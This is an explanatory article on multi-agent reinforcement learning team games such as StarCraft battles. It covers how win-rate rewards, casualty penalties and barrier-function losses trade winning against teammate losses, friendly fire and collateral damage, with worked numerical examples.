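# Winning and Safety in Team-Against-Team Games Played by Reinforcement Learning Agents

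## Team games, winning, and what counts as a loss

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, gets better at a task by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents at once, and much of the research sets one team of agents against another in simulated battles, races, robot sports and the defence of computer networks. The designers of such a team want it to win, but often they also want its members to survive, avoid hitting their own side, and leave bystanders unharmed.

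Winning and avoiding harm can conflict, but few experiments test this conflict directly. A direct test would need teams on both sides, an opponent that also learns, and a count of harm separate from the score. Most published work has only one or two of these.

### Policies, returns and teams

A policy is the rule by which an agent, or a whole team, chooses actions from what it observes. The rule may involve chance: Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define a policy as a mapping from each state of the world to a set of probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over a game, usually with a discount on later ones:

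R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on, while γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for a win at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the return from the start. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return includes only these rewards, so a harm that the reward does not penalize affects training only if it also makes winning less likely.

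In cooperative MARL, all the agents share one reward, so if one robot on a football team scores, every robot on the team receives the same reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes the standard model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At each step, all the agents choose actions simultaneously, each using only what it has itself observed. The state then changes, with probabilities that depend on all the actions together, and the team receives its reward. Since no agent sees the whole state, it usually helps to remember the past, so each agent's local policy maps its own history of actions and observations to its next action. The team's joint policy is the collection of these local policies.

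Under partial observation, the number of possible policies grows very quickly, as a small case of Amato's counting argument shows. An agent with two possible actions and two possible observations in a four-step game can meet 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different observation histories. It must choose between two actions for each history, so it has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible policies. A team of five such agents has 2⁷⁵ joint policies, roughly 4 × 10²², which is too many to search exhaustively even though the game is so small.

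Training normally takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can read the full state and every agent's observations. In centralised training with decentralised execution, which Amato calls the most common approach, the algorithm uses this information to adjust the policies, but after training each agent acts only on its own history. The algorithm may therefore have complete information about a teammate's death on the far side of the map, even though no other agent on the team could have seen it.

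### A StarCraft battle as the standard test

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, the environment that most of this field has used since. SMAC runs on StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. It leaves out the economy and keeps micromanagement, the fine control of individual units in a short battle. A separate learning agent controls each allied unit, and the game's own hand-written script controls the enemy.

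An agent can see up to 9 distance units away but shoot only 6, so it has to move before it can fire at most of what it sees. It can step in one of four directions, attack a particular enemy within range, or stop; medical units heal instead of attacking. The agent observes the distance and health of living teammates within sight. Dead teammates and those out of sight don't appear in its observations, so it can't tell them apart. The battle ends when one army has no units left or when time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The goal is to maximize the win rate, which is the share of battles won.

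The original release had 22 scenarios, from three marines against three marines to uneven fights that require a particular tactic. In one of the uneven fights, six allied units must block a narrow passage to hold off twenty-four attackers. In its median training run, QMIX, a method that learns a value for each agent's actions and combines them into a value for the team, won 100% of test games in the three-marine battle and none in the passage battle. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer team-combat benchmark, reports that by 2021, though, the best published win rates on most of the popular maps were close to 100%.

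The win rate does not count survivors, so a team that wins with one unit left scores the same as a team that loses none. In another SMAC scenario, seven allied units face thirty-two enemies that run at their targets and explode. Samvelyan and colleagues say the task requires agents to sacrifice themselves. QMIX learned to spread its units out so that each explosion hit fewer of them, and it won nearly every time. Similarly, *Two-Bridge* (2026), which presents another StarCraft benchmark, points out that teams with similar win rates may fight quite differently, some concentrating their fire and others retreating while they shoot.

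### Scripted enemies and learning ones

A battle between two armies sounds like a competitive problem, yet researchers class SMAC as cooperative. The reason is the script. Leroy, Pisane and Ernst (2022), in *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game*, start from a game in which both teams choose actions and note that fixing one team's policy turns it into a Dec-POMDP for the other. To see why, write *a* for the allied team's joint action, *b* for the enemy's, and P(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that state *s* leads to state *s′*. If the enemy picks *b* with fixed probabilities π(b | s), the allied team faces

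T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

and *b* has dropped out. The enemy's soldiers have become part of the environment, like terrain that moves and shoots. (If the script has a memory, the memory counts as part of the state.) Every allied policy then has one definite expected return, and it makes sense to ask which is best.

A team trained against a scripted enemy may learn to beat the script without learning to fight other opponents. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents exploit weaknesses in the built-in enemy and then do badly against opponents with different habits. It cites an experiment by Ellis and colleagues in which agents that received only their own identity number and the current time step performed about as well in SMAC as agents with all the usual information. Because these agents could not observe the enemy, their success is hard to explain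 unless they had learned something close to a fixed routine that works against the script.

In self-play, a team trains against itself or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. This means that π(b | s) in the formula changes during training, which changes the learner's environment, and that a policy's win rate depends on which opponent it faces. Hawili and colleagues use a five-against-five game in which the winner receives +1, the loser −1, and both receive 0 for a draw. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is always the other's loss, and a team's expected reward is its win rate minus its loss rate. Training can also mix self-play with other opponents. Their baseline teams (which also received some smaller rewards along the way) played their current selves in 60% of training games, one of their twelve latest saved copies in 20%, one of six fixed learned teams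 in 15%, and a scripted opponent in the remaining 5%. The study of equilibria addresses whether two learning teams settle, and where.

Leroy and colleagues tested how much the training opponent matters. They modified SMAC so that both armies could learn. They then trained 210 teams on each of two maps, some against a fixed script, some in self-play, and some in populations of five learning teams. Then all the teams played one another. Teams trained against the script did worst against this mixed field. The best teams came from the populations, with one exception where the differences were small, and self-play teams fell in between. However, on the larger map, with eight units a side, the script itself earned a higher rating than every trained team.

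Li and colleagues pitted eight learning algorithms against each other in pairs and found that win rates fluctuated throughout training and no algorithm did best in every scenario. A milder remedy is SMAC-HARD, an extension of SMAC. *MARPO* (2025) describes it as mixing several scripts, switching between them at random and offering an interface for self-play. All of these experiments have teams, and several have a learning opponent, but their results are measured by wins or ratings, with no separate limit or target for harm.

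### Four harms under one name

A safety cost is a number that measures harm separately from the reward. Kushwaha and colleagues give it the same form as the return. Each step has a cost c(s, a), and a designer can try to keep the expected discounted sum of these costs over a game low. Constrained Markov games build on this by having agents maximise return while keeping expected costs under set limits. This definition doesn't specify what to count as harm, and researchers working on team games have used the word "safety" for at least four different things.

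The most obvious loss is the death of a teammate. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), on simulated air combat, gives the whole team a bonus when it destroys an enemy aircraft and a deduction when it loses one of its own. Without such a deduction, a teammate's death can have little effect on a shared reward. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023) suggests that its team-based agents played carelessly partly because a teammate's death did not directly change the reward. This is an after-the-fact interpretation rather than the result of a controlled test, but it follows from how a shared reward works.

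Friendly fire is harm that a team does to itself. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game*, train small wheeled robots to chase an opponent and aim a laser at it. They subtract 10 from the reward whenever a teammate enters the shooting zone, even if the laser never hits the teammate. By contrast, *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports actual "friendly" kills, separately from opponents destroyed and aircraft lost.

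Collateral damage is harm to people, property or services outside the contest's own score. Suppose network defenders disconnect a server to shut out an intruder, and a clinic that depends on the server loses access to its patient records for an hour. The defenders have won, and none of them has been harmed. StarCraft battles of the SMAC type can't be used to study this kind of damage, because the map contains only two armies and some terrain, with no third party to harm. Kushwaha and colleagues point to two sets of test environments for side effects, AI Safety Gridworlds and SafeLife, but both came from general work on AI safety rather than work on team combat.

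Finally there is the broken rule, and the usual example is a collision. Li and Zhao subtract 10 when a robot hits an obstacle and another 10 when it hits the edge of the arena. Rules like this often apply at every single moment, not on average. For a self-driving car, Kushwaha and colleagues write the requirement as a minimum distance to other vehicles that the car must keep at each time step, so that one violation is already a failure. A penalty during training doesn't guarantee anything of the sort. The best camera-guided policy that Li and Zhao tested on real robots still had a collision rate of 36%. (Their opponent learned during training as well, but it was a single robot facing one to three, so this was hardly a contest between teams.)

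One event can belong under several of these headings. If a pilot shoots down a wingman, that counts as both friendly fire and a lost aircraft, while a wingman shot down by an enemy missile counts only as a loss. The counts can also move in opposite directions. A team could eliminate friendly fire by holding back every doubtful shot, and lose more of its members to the enemies it failed to hit. So a claim that a method makes a team "safer" is not very informative unless we know which count went down.

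### One team, four policies

The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates the conflict between winning and avoiding harm. A team of five agents fights the same fixed opponent many times, and its designer can choose among four trained policies. The only harm in the example is the loss of teammates.

| Policy | Games won | Teammates lost per game, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 80% | 3.0 |
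| Screen | 72% | 2.0 |
| Measured | 70% | 1.5 |
| Hold back | 5% | 0.2 |

Rush attacks at once. Screen sends some agents ahead to cover the others, Measured attacks only from good positions, and Hold back mostly stays out of range. The averages include all games, whether or not the team wins. A game that the team doesn't win may end in defeat or run out of time, so Hold back can win one game in twenty and still lose almost no agents.

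One policy beats another on both aims if it wins at least as often, loses no more teammates, and does strictly better on at least one of the two. No policy in the table beats another in this way. Moving from Rush to Screen lowers the win rate by 8 percentage points and saves 1.0 teammate per game. Moving from Screen to Measured lowers it by 2 points and saves 0.5, and moving from Measured to Hold back lowers it by 65 points and saves 1.3. Every step down the table lowers the win rate and saves teammates, so the same trade-off holds for all six pairs of policies.

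Suppose the designer now trains a fifth policy that wins 68% of games and loses 1.8 teammates. The designer can discard it whatever their priorities, because Measured wins more often and loses fewer teammates. As long as the team must pick one policy and stick to it, none of the original four can be ruled out this way. All four lie on the Pareto front, the set of policies for which any gain on one aim means doing worse on the other. Choosing among them requires a judgement, which the table does not provide, about how much winning a teammate is worth.

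The table also doesn't show how losses were distributed across games. Measured's average of 1.5 could come from losing one or two members in every game, or from losing none in 70% of games and all five in the other 30%.

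## Keeping teammates alive as a means to winning and as an aim in itself

A team can have two reasons to keep its members alive. Instrumental safety means keeping them alive because they help the team win, since a dead agent can't shoot, block or heal. Intrinsic safety means the designer counts a teammate's death as bad even in a game that the team wins. Comparing the returns from two won games, one with five survivors and one with a single survivor, shows which kind a reward contains. If the returns are the same, the reward favors keeping teammates alive only as far as they help to win. A reward for wins alone would rank Rush first among the four invented policies, even though it loses the most teammates.

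Instrumental safety can go a long way all the same. An old model of combat gives a rough idea of how far.

### How many survive a fight

Frederick Lanchester devised the model during the First World War, and MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives its main result in a few lines. Let R and G be the numbers of red and green units still fighting. Each red unit destroys r green units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red ones, so

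dR/dt = −gG  and  dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the first equation by the second gives rR dR = gG dG, and integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant

This is Lanchester's square law. If the units are equal (r = g), the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays the same throughout the fight. With five against four, that difference is 25 − 16 = 9. When the last of the four falls, G is 0, so R² = 9 and three of the five remain, rather than the one that simple subtraction would give. More of the larger side survives because it has more shooters from the start, and its advantage grows as the other side shrinks.

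In this model a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers, so early losses do disproportionate harm. If the team of five fights four equal enemies, it wins with three survivors. If it loses one agent before the fight, it loses 20% of its members but 36% of its strength, which drops from 25 to 16, and the two sides wipe each other out.

Splitting up weakens a team for the same reason. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins if everyone fights at once, but if green can fight the two halves of the red force one after the other, green wins and keeps nearly 60% of its units. So a team rewarded only for winning already has good reasons to stay together and avoid early deaths.

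The model assumes that every unit can fire at the enemy all the time, and MacKay concedes that it fits historical battles poorly. It more closely resembles a computer game, and *Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) builds on it to predict which units will be left after a StarCraft battle, adding a damage rate for each type of unit and a rule for which targets they shoot first. The model also leaves out luck, since it predicts a fixed number of survivors. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) points out that for the weaker side to win, the battle must at some moment become roughly even, and from there each side wins about half the time.

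For teams this small, the chance of winning is easy to calculate exactly if we assume that every living unit is equally likely to make the next kill. When five units face four, the team of four loses the next unit with probability 5/9 and the team of five with probability 4/9. Repeating this for every later position gives the larger team's chance of winning. Doing the same calculation for a team of four and comparing the results shows how much difference the fifth agent makes.

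| Enemies still alive | Chance of winning with five agents | With four agents | Difference made by the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| 3 | 89% | 74% | 15 points |
| 2 | 98% | 92% | 6 points |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.7 points |

The team of five has 2.6 survivors on average if a defeat counts as zero, slightly below the 3 that the square law gives. The last column is more useful because it measures the value of a fifth agent to a team whose only aim is to win. That value falls almost to zero before the fight is over.

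### What a reward for winning protects

Samvelyan and colleagues describe SMAC's default reward as giving points for damage dealt to the enemy, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for a win, with the total scaled down to a maximum of about 20. They list no deduction for the team's own dead. Agents in this kind of battle still learn to protect themselves. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight environment modelled on SMAC, reports that trained units tend to move away just as their health becomes dangerously low, and nearby teammates take the fire instead. This is the researchers' own reading of how one selected model per scenario behaved. Retreating makes sense under the square law, because a marine that is nearly dead shoots as hard as one at full health. Pulling it back for a moment preserves all of its firepower, though another unit takes some damage.

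The effect of such tactics can be large. One SMAC scenario sets five marines against six. Under the square law, the five would lose with √(36 − 25) ≈ 3.3 enemies left standing, and each would have to be 36/25 = 1.44 times as effective as each enemy to break even. A hand-written script controlling the five never won, but Samvelyan and colleagues report that QMIX won 70% of its test games. The marines on both sides are identical, so the trained team must have made up the gap through tactics.

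This protection ends when the last enemy falls, because survivors then have no further use. If the same agents had to fight again, three survivors could beat two more enemies with about two agents left (3² − 2² = 5, and √5 ≈ 2.2), while a single survivor would probably lose. A designer who trains agents on isolated battles but plans to use the same robots repeatedly has therefore left out most of the reason for keeping them alive.

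Protection also fails for an agent the team no longer needs to win. When five agents face one remaining enemy, the fifth adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of winning. If pulling a damaged agent out of enemy fire raised the risk of running out of time by one percentage point, the reward would favour leaving it there.

A decoy is the most awkward case, because the team wins by losing an agent. Five equal units against five would normally draw, but the team wins if one agent lures three enemies away and dies without hitting any of them. The remaining four beat the two enemies that stayed behind (4² − 2² = 12), then beat the other three when they return (12 − 3² = 3), with about 1.7 units left.

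Learning algorithms find this tactic. On SMAC's narrow-passage map, *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one or two units drawing most of the enemies to the far side of the arena and dying there. The rest of the team hides in a corner, beats the few enemies that come its way, and then attacks the main group from behind. *S2RL* (2022) reports a similar decoy on the same map and calls it doomed, though it describes teammates coming to rescue the decoy. Designers who want agents to protect teammates more than winning requires can penalize the team for each death, as *UneVEn* (2020) and Hawili and colleagues do in their team games.

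### A training loss built from deaths

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics*, begin by arguing that survival is a means to winning, because a team cannot win if its players keep getting eliminated. Early in training, the agents estimate future reward poorly, but the simulator records every death exactly. The method therefore uses deaths as a second training signal alongside the reward.

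The form of the signal comes from control theory. A barrier function gives every state of the world a number, B(s), and it certifies that a policy is safe if three conditions hold. B must be zero or less in every starting state. It must be positive in every unsafe state. And at each step from a state s to the next state s′ it must satisfy

B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ) B(s)

for some fixed λ between 0 and 1. A system that starts at or below zero can then never rise above it, which means that it never reaches an unsafe state.

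Hazra and colleagues build their barrier function from the number of dead agents:

B(s) = (agents dead at s) + γ_B B(s′)

B works like the return, with deaths in place of rewards and a discount factor γ_B of 0.5. Suppose one agent dies at the third state of a game and nobody else dies. Ignoring the end of the game, B from that point on is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. It is 1 one step before the death and 0.5 two steps before, so B rises as the death approaches. Because the discount is strong, a death ten steps away adds only about 0.002.

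The loss term penalizes every step at which the third condition fails. It is the average, over all the states the team visited, of

max( B(s′) − (1 − λ) B(s), 0 )

In the example, B takes the values 0.5, 1, 2, 2, and so on. With λ = 0.1, chosen here for illustration, the first two steps contribute 0.55 and 1.1, and every step after the death contributes 0.2. Hazra and colleagues compute this loss for the whole team. They considered and rejected a separate loss for each agent, partly because an agent's death also depends on what its teammates did.

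Training now has two losses to reduce, one for the return and one for the barrier. Each has a gradient, the direction in which a change to the network's weights would raise that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Call the gradients g_Q for the return and g_B for the barrier. If the angle between them is more than 90°, a step that lowers one loss raises the other. In that case the algorithm removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

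g_Q⁺ = g_Q − (g_Q · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

g_B⁺ = g_B − (g_B · g_Q / ‖g_Q‖²) g_Q

It then averages the two results. For example, a network with only two weights might have g_Q = (2, 0) and g_B = (−1, 1). Their plain average, (0.5, 0.5), is at right angles to g_B, so a small step against it would barely change the barrier loss. The projection gives (1, 1) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 1), and a small step against it lowers both losses.

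Hazra and colleagues also varied the weights in this average on two StarCraft scenarios. In most cases, equal weights did better than weights favouring either loss, judged by how often the team reached a win rate of at least 60%, 80% or 90%. Placing moderate weight on avoiding deaths therefore helped the team to win, as the instrumental argument predicts.

In the main StarCraft tests, the researchers compared their method with six others on the harder SMAC maps, where the team is usually outnumbered. All of these methods are distributional, meaning they predict the whole spread of possible returns, not only the average. The new method reached high win rates in a larger share of evaluations than the others did. But it also used a redesigned network for each agent, so the barrier loss may not account for all of the difference. On the easy maps, the researchers added the barrier loss to ordinary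 QMIX without that redesign, and they describe the improvement as marginal.

The second set of tests used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with ten cars that share one reward. A car that crashes or leaves the road is out for the rest of the episode. During evaluation, the episode ended as soon as any car was out, so each car's survival mattered to the whole group because it let all ten keep earning reward. Hazra and colleagues also report strong results against the other methods in these tests. There was no opposing team, and the StarCraft tests had only the scripted one.

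### Whether the team became safer

The paper's abstract claims an improvement in safety as well as in task completion, but the paper measures StarCraft performance by the share of battles won and gives no casualty figures. Win rates carry some information about deaths, because a team that the enemy wipes out has lost everyone. They are a poor substitute for a death count, though, because they can rise even as deaths increase. A team of five that wins 60% of its battles with four survivors, and loses everyone in the rest, averages 2.6 deaths per battle. If it changes its tactics and wins 80% with two survivors, the average rises to 3.4.

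The paper's definition of safety is also very loose. A game counts as safe if the number of deaths stays at or below a threshold, and the algorithm applies the barrier loss only when the team exceeds it. Hazra and colleagues advise against a threshold of zero, arguing that it could pull the team away from the best policy when some casualties are unavoidable. They suggest, as an example, n − 1 for a team of n agents. A team of five could then lose four members in a game that still counts as safe. A team that wins a StarCraft battle always has at least one survivor, so every victory would count as safe. Safety would then be only a means to winning, since the loss would apply only when the whole team had died.

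The barrier function has a further problem, which a lower threshold wouldn't fix. Dead units stay dead in these battles, and Hazra and colleagues did not let crashed cars return, so the number of dead agents never falls during a game. B adds up the present and future numbers of dead, so it can't fall either. But the third condition requires B to shrink by at least the fraction λ at every step. B can meet this condition without falling only if it is zero, which means that nobody has died and nobody will. The first condition also requires a game without deaths, because B is never negative and can be zero at the start only if nobody dies during the game.

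The end of the episode is a partial exception. The sum has fewer future terms there, so with one dead agent B falls from 1.75 to 1.5 to 1 over the last three states, and the final step meets the condition if λ is at most 1/3. B falls because the game is ending, even though the agent is still dead.

In any game where an agent dies, the function can't certify anything, and the loss works as a penalty. The loss is zero if nobody dies, doubles if two agents die together instead of one, and keeps accumulating for as long as the game continues. This penalty may well save agents, which would be easy to check by counting deaths with and without it. But it can't guarantee that deaths stay below some level, because training weighs it against the return.

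### Survival as part of the goal

Another approach is to choose a game in which the score depends on how many agents survive. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025) studies such a game between two learning teams of a hundred agents each. Blue agents try to cross a grid to reach a target, and Red agents try to stop them. Blue's reward is 100 times the fraction of its agents that reach the target alive, and Red receives the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum.

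With so many agents, tracking each one would take a lot of computation. The mean-field approach replaces the individual positions with the share of each team in each cell of the grid. All the agents on a team follow the same policy, which depends on the agent's position, whether it is still active, and how both teams are spread over the grid.

Fighting depends on local numbers. If Red has a larger share of its team in a cell than Blue has, each Blue agent there drops out with probability

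15 × (Red's share − Blue's share)

up to a maximum of 1. With 30% of Red and 28% of Blue in the same cell, that is a 30% risk per step for each Blue agent, and a lead of about 7 percentage points makes it a certainty. When Blue has the larger share, the multiplier for Red's losses is only 5, which gives the defenders an advantage. Agents that drop out never come back.

In one test, Blue starts in two equal groups and all of Red is together. The Blue groups merge before they meet Red, so both teams have 100% of their members in the same cell, the difference is zero, and every Blue agent arrives safely. If the groups had gone one at a time, Red would have had a lead of 50 percentage points each time and eliminated both. Dividing forces is a disadvantage here, as in Lanchester's model, but the reward also depends directly on how many agents get through. A plan that delivers 90 agents scores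 higher than one that delivers 60, even if both would win a game that only required reaching the target.

Jeloka and colleagues played their trained teams against teams from four other learning methods. Their Blue team scored 76 against their own Red team, meaning about 76 of 100 agents arrived alive, while the other Blue teams scored between 0 and 62 against the same defenders. They also estimated that an opponent who adapted to each policy could lower Blue's result by about 5 points and Red's by about 26, so Blue's arrival rate seems fairly robust, at least in this simulated game.

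The score still doesn't treat survival as an aim in itself. An agent that stays alive at the edge of the map earns nothing, just like a dead one. Suppose one plan gets 80 agents to the target and loses 20, while another gets 70 there and keeps the other 30 alive outside it. The first scores 80 and the second 70, so training favors the plan with 20 deaths. In one of the games that Jeloka and colleagues describe, a Blue group found its corridor blocked and turned towards another target, where Red eliminated the whole group. The 24 agents missing from the average of 76 may have died on the way or survived without arriving, and the reward is the same in either case.

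## One reward with a price on each loss

In the crossing game, an agent that stayed alive without reaching the target earned nothing. A designer who wants every survivor to count can instead subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each teammate lost. If a win pays 1 and any other result pays 0, the expected return of a policy π, leaving discounting aside, is

J(π) = P(win) − w × E[teammates lost]

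The loss weight w is how much winning probability the designer will give up to save one teammate. With w = 0.1, saving one teammate per game is worth 10 percentage points of win rate. J is still an expected sum of rewards (1 for a win, −w for each death), so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it.

### Which policy comes out best

The four invented policies get these scores at four different weights:

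| Policy | w = 0.05 | w = 0.067 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush (wins 80%, loses 3.0) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Screen (72%, 2.0) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.32 | −0.48 |
| Measured (70%, 1.5) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Hold back (5%, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.07 |

Rush is best at low weights. Moving from Rush to Measured lowers the win rate by 10 points and saves 1.5 teammates, so the two tie when w = 0.10/1.5, or about 0.067. Measured is best from there until w = 0.5. Moving from Measured to Hold back lowers the win rate by 65 points and saves 1.3 teammates, so Measured ties with Hold back when w = 0.65/1.3, or 0.5.

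Between these thresholds, changing the weight doesn't change which policy is best. A designer could raise w sevenfold, from 0.07 to 0.49, and the best policy would still be Measured. Raising it to 0.51 would then cut the win rate from 70% to 5%. Real teams have far more than four policies available, so the steps would usually be smaller, but a designer still can't assume that a slightly higher weight will produce a slightly more careful team.

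Discounting can push a team over a threshold without any change to w. Suppose deaths happen around step 20 and wins around step 100, with a discount factor of 0.99. At the start of the game, a death then counts for 0.82 of its penalty and a win for 0.37 of its value. This makes the effective weight 2.2 times the one the designer set, so a weight of 0.3 acts like 0.67, and the best policy is Hold back instead of Measured.

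### Why Screen is never best

Screen does not score highest in any column of the table, and no other weight would change that. It beats Rush only if w is above 0.08, because it saves one teammate but lowers the win rate by 8 points. It beats Measured only if w is below 0.04, because Measured saves another half a teammate and lowers the win rate by only 2 more points, or 4 points per teammate. No weight meets both conditions, since a designer who would give up 8 points of win rate to save a teammate would also give up 4.

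This can be true even of a policy on the Pareto front, which no other policy beats on both aims. To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with teammates lost on the horizontal axis and games won on the vertical one. All points with the same score J lie on a straight line with slope w, and higher scores lie on parallel lines further up and to the left. The best policy is the last point the line touches as it slides in that direction. That point is always on the convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points.

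Screen lies slightly inside the rubber band. At 2.0 teammates lost, the straight edge from Rush to Measured is at a win rate of 73.3%, while Screen, with the same losses, wins only 72% of its games. A sliding line therefore always reaches Rush or Measured last.

A team could reach any point along that edge by choosing randomly between Rush and Measured before each game. If it played Rush with probability 1/3 and Measured with probability 2/3, it would win 73.3% of its games and lose 2.0 teammates per game on average, which is better than Screen. All five agents would have to use the same random draw, because if two rushed while three waited for a good position, the team would be playing neither policy.

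Some designers would still prefer Screen to the mixture. If Rush always loses exactly three teammates, the mixture loses three in a third of its games, whereas Screen might never lose more than two. A fixed penalty per death cannot capture this preference, because the total penalty is the same for two games with two deaths each as for one game with four deaths and one with none.

### How a price can teach a team to flee

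These comparisons are between trained policies, which a team doesn't have at the start of training. Suppose an untrained team that fights wins 2% of its games and loses 4.5 teammates on average, while one that runs away wins no games and loses 0.2. Fighting scores 0.02 − 4.5w and running scores −0.2w. Running scores higher when 4.3w exceeds 0.02, which happens when the weight w is above about 0.005.

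That is less than a tenth of the weight at which Measured first overtakes Rush. With w = 0.1, the designer hopes the team will learn Measured, which would score 0.55. But the untrained team scores −0.43 for fighting and −0.02 for running, so early training favours running. The team then fights less and has fewer chances to improve. If it kept losing 4.5 teammates per fight, it would have to raise its win rate from 2% to 43% before fighting scored higher than running.

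This learned passivity isn't inevitable, because learning algorithms try random actions, and a team may start losing fewer agents well before it starts winning. Bonuses for damaging the enemy also help, but they can keep a team from learning a better strategy. On SMAC's narrow-passage map, Samvelyan and colleagues found that all the methods they tested settled for the partial reward from damaging enemy units and did not learn to move to the passage before fighting.

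One remedy is to begin with w = 0 and raise it once the team can win. Say the team has learned Rush and the designer wants a final weight of 0.4. At that weight, Rush scores −0.40 and running scores −0.08, so a sudden jump from 0 to 0.4 could still teach the team to flee. An intermediate stop at 0.2 is safer. There Rush scores 0.20, Measured 0.40 and running −0.04, so the team has a reason to improve on Rush and no reason to run. Once it has learned Measured, the designer can raise the weight to 0.4, where Measured scores 0.10 and still beats running. The difficulty is that designers don't know these numbers in advance, so they have to watch the win rate and back off if it collapses. (Training can also adjust the price automatically to keep losses under a limit.)

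A designer can also keep the penalty constant and increase the danger gradually. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, did this with simulated cars at a road junction. Each car can only accelerate or brake, and it relies on messages from the other cars because it cannot see them. The penalty for a collision is 10. With that penalty alone, cars could avoid most of the loss by standing still, so at every step each car also loses 0.01 times the number of steps it has spent in the junction. Over a full 40-step game, a stationary car would lose 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 8.2, slightly less than the penalty for one collision. In the 60-step version, it would lose 18.3.

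Singh and colleagues trained cars that had no opponents. They kept the arrival rate of new cars low for the first 250 rounds of training and then raised it steadily over the next 1,000, from 0.05 to 0.2 in the medium-difficulty version. With their own method, 89% of test games in that version had no collision. They don't give results without the gradual increase, so it's unclear how much it contributed.

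### Prices in published rewards

Designers of team-combat rewards have accounted for losses in quite different ways. Besides the junction task, Singh and colleagues trained ten marines to find and kill three enemies in the original StarCraft. The wargame in *Learning Cohesive Behaviors Across Scales for Semi-Cooperative Agents* (Sawtell, Kitchen and colleagues, 2024) reduces the final reward by a factor when a side has lost too many of its forces. The table compares these two rewards with three from earlier sections.

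| Reward | Payment for success | Charge for own losses | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues (default) | 200 for a win, 10 per kill, points for damage | None in the listed values, but optional | Win rate |
| Singh and colleagues (combat) | 5 per enemy in the scenario for a win, points for damage | Up to 1 per agent for lost health | Win rate, length of game |
| *Two-Bridge* (MaskPPO) | 25 for reaching a beacon or 10 for killing all enemies, 1 per kill, points for damage | 0.05 per health point, 1 per death, 10 if all die | Win rate, how games ended |
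| *Two-Bridge* (MAPPO, QMIX) | The same | 0.05 per health point, 10 if all die | Win rate, how games ended |
| *DRG-MAPPO* | For a win and for each kill, sizes not given | For a defeat and for each aircraft lost, sizes not given | Win rate, average reward |
| Sawtell and colleagues | Share of target locations held at the end | Final reward multiplied by a factor below 1 | Where forces went, how often they fought |

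None of the four papers that report win rates gives casualty counts alongside them, so readers can't tell how many units any of these penalties saved. Some outcomes partly show losses. A "combat loss" in *Two-Bridge* means that all five friendly marines died. In *DRG-MAPPO*'s two-against-two air battles, the side with more surviving aircraft at the end wins, so a winning team lost fewer aircraft than the enemy.

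Researchers who use SMAC can set their own penalties for damage received and allied deaths. A penalty of 10 per allied death, equal to the bonus for a kill, would be 10/200 = 0.05 of the reward for a win, which isn't enough to move the team from Rush to Measured in the invented example. SMAC also offers a simpler reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat. A win is then 2 points better than a defeat, so a penalty of 0.2 per death corresponds to w = 0.1. Samvelyan and colleagues strongly discourage tuning the reward separately for each scenario, since benchmarks are meant to compare methods under similar conditions. A designer who cares about casualties may still have good reason to do it, because a penalty that works on one map could make the team passive on a harder one.

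Singh and colleagues' combat reward includes several terms that discourage waiting. An agent loses 0.01 points for each step outside combat, or 0.6 over a full 60-step game. That is less than the 1-point penalty for losing all its health, but the reward also deducts three times the agent's remaining health at the end of the game, with health on a scale from 0 to 1. After a win, the agent receives 15 points (5 for each of the three enemies) plus three times its remaining health.

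It isn't clear from the paper whether the deduction also applies to winners. If it does, the two health terms cancel, and a win earns the same reward whether the agent ends unhurt or nearly dead, apart from the effect of health lost along the way. If it applies only when the team fails to win, an agent that hides all game in perfect health loses 3.6 points, while one that dies in a failed attack loses little more than 1. After a defeat, both also lose three times the remaining health of every living enemy, or 9 points if all three are unhurt and less if the attack did some damage. On either reading, when the team does not win, an agent loses more points by staying alive than by dying. This is roughly the opposite of a penalty on losses, and it should discourage hiding. The trained team won 87% of its games.

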